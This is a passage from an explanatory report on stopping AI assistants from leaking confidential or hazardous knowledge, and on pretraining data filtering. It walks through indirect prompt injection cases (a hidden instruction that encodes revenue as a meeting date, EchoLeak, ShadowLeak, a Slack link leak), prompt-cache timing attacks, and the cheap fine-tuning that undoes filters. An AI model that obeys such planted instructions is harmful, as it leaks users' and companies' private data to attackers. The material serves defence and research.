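readers(answer) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(source n).

The symbol ∩ means that a person must be on every list. The dependency records that help with deletion would also make this possible. But the notes would become less useful as they drew on more sources, because one restricted passage in a long summary would hide all of it from most employees.

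### What a correct filter still reveals

The filter applies access lists even when they are wrong. Someone may have saved the salary file years ago in a folder that every employee can open. The mistake may have gone unnoticed because nobody looked there, but an assistant that searches every permitted folder will find the file. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Microsoft Copilot customers had found it could let them read personnel documents and the chief executive's emails.

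Employees can also infer a secret from documents that are harmless on their own. The seventh employee may be allowed to read a booking for a property valuer, an invoice for surveying hall 3 and a notice that freezes hiring there. Together they suggest that the company plans to sell the hall, which is the secret in the memo. She could work this out herself, but an assistant can do it in answer to one question. Checking her permission for each document can't prevent this, because she is allowed to read all of them.

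Embeddings need the same protection as text. In 2023, Morris and colleagues showed that a trained model could recover 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. OpenAI's default chunks are 25 times as long and should be harder to recover word for word, but a rough reconstruction of the memo could be enough to reveal its contents. If the company hides the memo's text but leaves the index file in a backup that the whole IT department can open, it has not really restricted the memo to six people.

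### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model reads its instructions and its documents as one stretch of text, so a document can contain instructions that the model follows. This is called indirect prompt injection. A permission check on the user doesn't stop it, because the attacker acts through a user who has permission.

Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides a line asking for the reply to use a project's revenue, in millions, as the date. Alice asks her assistant to draft an answer. It finds the revenue of $7 million in her files and proposes 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the draft, which gives Bob the figure. A filter that scans outgoing messages for confidential numbers would probably miss the leak too.

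In 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw of this type, now known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email along with the employee's own documents, it could follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web request that the attacker could see. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls this the first real-world attack of its kind on a working product to require no click from the victim.

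Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customers who had been attacked. A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's research agent when users had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the agent's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected it. The developers fixed ShadowLeak in August 2025.

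To prevent such leaks, Bhatt and colleagues propose checking the permissions of everyone involved in an exchange, not only those of the person using the assistant. Because Bob isn't allowed to read the revenue document, the software would leave it out of the context window or ask Alice for explicit consent. This stops the email attack even if the model follows the hidden instruction, since the figure isn't in the context window. However, a reply to an outsider can draw on very little without someone's approval.

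It is less clear that the rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because the attacker was not a recipient of Copilot's answer and the data left through a web request. The company would also have to count the sender of every retrieved email as a participant, or prevent the assistant from contacting outside addresses.

### The context window and shared caches

The company should assume that a user can obtain anything the software puts into their context window. Following an instruction to keep a passage confidential is a learned behaviour, and the user can try to get around it as many times as they like. If several people share a conversation, the company should assume that each of them can obtain anything in its context window.

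A Cartridge or document adapter needs the same treatment, because the software can't hide one of its documents from someone who loads it. If the company makes a Cartridge from the 150-document folder, only people allowed to read all 150 documents should be able to load it.

A prompt cache shared between users can reveal what one of them sent, even if it never shows the text to the others. A model starts answering sooner when the cache already holds the beginning of the prompt, so a user can send a guess, time the response, and learn whether somebody else recently sent the same text. Gu and colleagues reported in 2025 that seven of the 17 commercial services they tested appeared to share caches among all their customers. Wu and colleagues showed the same year that an attacker on a shared server could reconstruct another user's prompt piece by piece by watching the order in which the server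 answered requests.

The attacker has to match the prompt from its first token, so the attack is easiest when most of the prompt is a known template. That is likely inside one company, where every prompt may begin with the same instructions. The seventh employee could try "The board will sell hall 3 in March", then April, then May. Keeping a separate cache for each customer doesn't prevent this, because she and the six work for the same customer. The company would need a separate cache for each permission group, and would have to process shared documents once for each group.

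### Testing with a planted secret

There is little good evidence on how often these leaks happen. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes a survey in which 47% of security leaders said their organisation had exposed sensitive data through an AI tool, and 77% of those incidents involved a tool the company had approved. The survey came from BlackFog, which sells security products and benefits from a high figure. It also focuses on data that employees send to AI tools, rather than on an assistant showing the memo to the wrong colleague.

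A company can get better evidence by testing its own system. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) recommends planting a canary, an invented secret that appears nowhere else, in a document that only a test user may read. The tester then puts a harmless instruction in a public document and asks a question likely to retrieve both. The canary must not appear in a link, a tool call or any other output that leaves the authorised user's view. Security researchers at PromptArmor had found this kind of flaw in Slack's assistant. A message in a public channel could make the assistant put private information in a link. Slack fixed the flaw and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

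For the memo, the tester could add an invented price for hall 3 to a copy that only the six can read, have one of them ask about it, and then log in as the seventh employee. She should try the search, the shared notes, the stored answers and an agent that reads files directly. If the price appears, the log should show which route it took. Kota advises repeating the test whenever the company changes the model, the index, the permission rules or how the assistant displays links.

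## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of reach

A determined misuser's access to the process report depends partly on who runs the model. A company that hosts a model can check users' identities, scan their questions and the model's answers, and close accounts. If people can download the weights, they can remove any filters, train the model further and pass on copies, and the developer can't recall those copies. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, therefore urges particular care with open-weight models.

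Hosting a model is not complete protection either. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that people have found jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that take little effort, even for services that scan inputs and outputs. What the weights contain therefore matters to hosts too. Because relearning tests show that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, several groups have tried to stop models from learning it in the first place.

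### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a subject before a model is first trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, then tested them with the biology questions from WMDP, which serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

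Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Software then searches all the training documents and keeps any that contain fewer than two of these terms. More than 90% pass.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $11,000 at $3.85 per chip-hour.

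The stronger version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final phase with more scientific text. The weaker version used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that the number of training tokens was the same for all models.

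Multiple-choice scores can be misleading here, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they showed the models no options and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

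### Retraining the filtered models

To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents for two passes. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

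This is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, and that someone who already had suitable documents could undo the filter for less than $100.

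Obtaining those documents may be an attacker's main obstacle. Building the WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

If the contents of the chemical company's process report appear nowhere else, an attacker would need the report itself to add them to a model trained without it, and would then already have the information they wanted. Leaving a private document out of training is therefore a stronger protection than filtering out a subject covered in thousands of public papers.

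O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about the subject to the final phase of training, hoping to make relearning even harder. This did not help convincingly and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false texts taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Models trained on text without insults and abuse are sometimes easier to prompt into producing them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that stating a scientific fact requires precise information found in only a few documents, while rudeness requires no special knowledge.

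### Dangerous text in the context window

A filtered model can still use information in its context window. For an open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts but, like the unfiltered model, did well with the right abstract in the context window.

Circuit breaking prevented this. It trains LoRA adapters in several layers of a finished model to keep the layers' outputs the same on harmless text, but to make them unrelated to the original outputs on text about the forbidden subject, so that the cosine similarity between old and new is close to zero. Later layers then receive scrambled information, even if the answer is in the context window.

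Circuit breaking alone fails quickly under fine-tuning, even on Wikipedia text, and filtering alone fails when the hazardous text is in the context window. Models with both defences resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the subject and also gave them the abstracts, every defence failed.

The open-book questions had to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a text, but not that it would help a person who could read the same text.

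### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A filter always misses something, and it gives the model no training signal about the subject it removes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject while it is still learning everything else. They tested this on medicine, chosen as a harmless subject, with models of up to about 1 billion weights.

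The method first removes the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. Ordinary pretraining on the rest lowers the loss as usual. After every 50 steps, the software takes one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(remaining text)

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text),

where η is the size of an ordinary step and c is 5, or 3 for the largest model. Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but here the ordinary steps in between repair most of the damage to other subjects. The extra steps add about 2% to the computing.

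Training software keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to calculate the next step. When Glarou and Jaggi used the same averages for both kinds of step, the models became far worse at biology, and a few steps of fine-tuning removed nearly all the additional loss on medical text. Keeping separate averages for each kind avoided most of this.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. This table gives the number of tokens needed, in millions:

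| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER made recovery about 20 times slower than document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, or about as much text as 350 of the chemical company's documents.

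### Why filtering looks so weak here

The filtered model in this experiment recovered after 0.10 million tokens, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 300 million, about 3,000 times as many. Most of this gap is probably because the two experiments define recovery differently.

O'Brien and colleagues asked whether the model could answer questions about the subject. Glarou and Jaggi asked whether it could predict the next token of a medical paper, which depends partly on vocabulary and style. A model can pick those up quickly without learning much medicine. They also measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which makes it possible to check. These are the results for the 521-million-weight models, relative to the unfiltered model, so that 0 would mean full recovery:

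| Method | Extra loss before fine-tuning | Extra loss once PubMed prediction had recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

After fine-tuning on 120,000 tokens, the model trained with document filtering predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. But it was no better at medical questions than before fine-tuning. Its loss on the right answers was 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's, which means it gave a typical token of those answers less than a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The model had not recovered by the standard of *Deep Ignorance*.

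Medicine is also a much broader subject than the one O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, and bits of it turn up in all sorts of documents. The models in *DETER* were smaller and were trained on far less text, about 21 billion tokens for the largest. An unfiltered model of that kind contains relatively little medical knowledge, so it is easier for a filtered model to match. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the training settings that made each attack fastest.

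DETER looks less impressive on medical questions in the same table. Once fine-tuning had restored PubMed prediction, the model was about equally bad at these questions under DETER and token filtering, although restoring prediction took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning under DETER. The two methods again ended up level on these questions when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models. DETER clearly slows relearning, but the factor of 20 applies to predicting papers, not to answering medical questions.

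### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard a whole report on a drought, even if only one sentence in it is about a disease. Rathi and Radford's method labels every token and filters out only those about the unwanted subject, which was again medicine. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, software replaces them with a marker that means "hidden".

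A model with 1.8 billion weights trained using the second version predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects.

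In a relearning test, the model with hidden tokens needed about 13 times as much fine-tuning as one treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. At 1 billion weights, Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller advantage for token filtering, about double the figure for document filtering, so the size of the advantage depends on the set-up.

A model can learn to refuse questions on a subject filtered out of its training, but how well it does so depends on the filtering method. After some training in refusing medical questions, models with hidden tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model with hidden tokens only has to detect that a question contains words it was never trained on.

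Labelling errors remain a problem. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text than necessary partly makes up for these errors, but somewhat weakens the model's knowledge of other subjects.

### Giving the subject its own weights

Selective gradient masking tolerates labelling errors better. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which confined the learning of virology to chosen parts of a model with 0.7 billion weights so that those parts could be deleted. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small share of the weights in each layer for the unwanted subject, and treat the training text in three ways:

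- For text that a classifier confidently assigns to the subject, training changes only the reserved weights.
- For text that is confidently about something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so that the others learn to work without them.
- For uncertain text, training proceeds normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates classifier errors because the model soon comes to rely mainly on the reserved weights to predict text on the subject, so texts the classifier missed mostly change those weights too. In a test with stories in English and Spanish, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled tokens of Spanish. After the deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens.

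Shilov and colleagues then used masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the model's ability to predict biology articles, compared with 13 million after RMU. The attacker needed 85 million tokens when the biology articles had been removed before training, and 92 million when medicine, chemistry and environmental articles had been removed as well, but the wider removal left the model with less knowledge of those subjects. Masking kept more of this knowledge but needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability.

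These token counts are hundreds of times higher than those in *DETER*, although both experiments measured how well a model predicts text. The unfiltered model in this experiment had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, which probably made it harder to match. Such counts are useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but not for estimating how many tokens it takes to break a safeguard in general.

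### Filtering in protein models

Biologists also use models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some leave data on viruses out of the training set as a precaution. In October, Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this works by training models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models, as in the experiments on language. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance on two of the three tasks, predicting sequences and predicting the effects of mutations. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than $80 of computing.

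The data are public, so an attacker would not face the $200,000 expense that might protect a language model. The attacker's cost did rise with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become substantial for much larger models. They conclude that, for now, developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

### What developers do now

Filtering is already common. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among the developers that have adopted it, and Maiwald and colleagues describe it as widely used in production models. The quality of these filters is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A company choosing an open-weight model therefore can't assume that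 one described as filtered has anything like the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance*.

### A database for trusted users

The open-book result suggests a use for filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a host could keep dual-use knowledge, which has both helpful and harmful applications, in a separate database. The model would search it only for trusted users. Everyone else would get a model with neither the facts in its weights nor access to the database. (A limited memory language model would extend this to almost all facts.)

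The chemical company could do this with its process report by leaving it out of all fine-tuning and keeping it in the document store, under the same permission checks as the board memo. Somebody who stole the weights would then get a model that had not been trained on the report. Circuit breaking would stop the model from using the passages these engineers need, so the company would have to turn it off for them. The software could do that because circuit breaking is contained in an adapter.

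This proposal is untested and faces serious objections. The most obvious is that a filtered model with a web search tool can find the information without the database if it is public. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model probably adds little in such cases, because the person could use the search tool directly.

Some evidence supports this reply. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube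 as the most helpful resource.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may help more.

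The trial also raises a doubt about the value of filtering. The participants had access to models with no biological knowledge removed. If that knowledge added little to an internet search, removing it would have prevented little harm. Filtering is most valuable if models come to know things that people can't easily find, or can combine scattered facts better than a novice could.

But a model that capable might also be able to work out the missing facts, including those in the company's process report, in which case locking them in a database would not help. Maiwald and colleagues found a limited version of this when they fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. The fine-tuning closed 63% of the model's original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set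 of tests. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* apparently could not infer the answers, since they scored no better than chance when they weren't shown the answer options, but they were small and not very capable.

Rathi and Radford also worry that larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter or from a handful found by search. They still expect filtering to be useful, because a model that has to reason its way to an answer writes more text for a monitor to check. That helps when a host can monitor the model, but not when an attacker runs it on their own computer.

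Filtering may also make a model less useful to legitimate researchers. Filters remove harmless text too, and more than half of the documents that Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed were not medical. A trusted researcher could retrieve individual papers from the database, but the model reading them would have had little training in the field. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it in pretraining.

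As with unlearning, the developer could instead give trusted users a version that contains the hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest creating this version by training the filtered model on the removed material. Selective gradient masking produces both versions in one run, since the developer can keep a copy of the model from before the deletion.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this to several subjects. Each layer of their model has a core that is always on and a small module for each restricted subject:

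output = core(h) + Σ m_i · E_i(h),

where h is the layer's input, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if the user may have that subject and 0 otherwise. They trained such a model with 800 million weights, with modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering out its subject, and switching several on together did no harm, unlike the adapters that lost much of their benefit when combined. The pattern held for models with up to 5 billion weights. In the relearning tests, though, the attacker had only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that one with more could recover part of the knowledge.

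A module probably gives a researcher better help than a database, because the model has learned the subject and doesn't depend on finding the right passage. But the module is a file of weights that somebody could steal and run without any checks. With a database, the host can log each passage it hands over and withdraw a document at any time.

Either way, someone has to decide whom to trust. *ABC-Bench* points to proposals for identity checks that would give accredited researchers access to the most sensitive abilities, and suggests blocking everyone from one of the abilities it tested. The chemical company already knows the engineers who need its process report, but a public AI service would have to judge strangers, including students and independent researchers with good reasons to ask and no institution to vouch for them.
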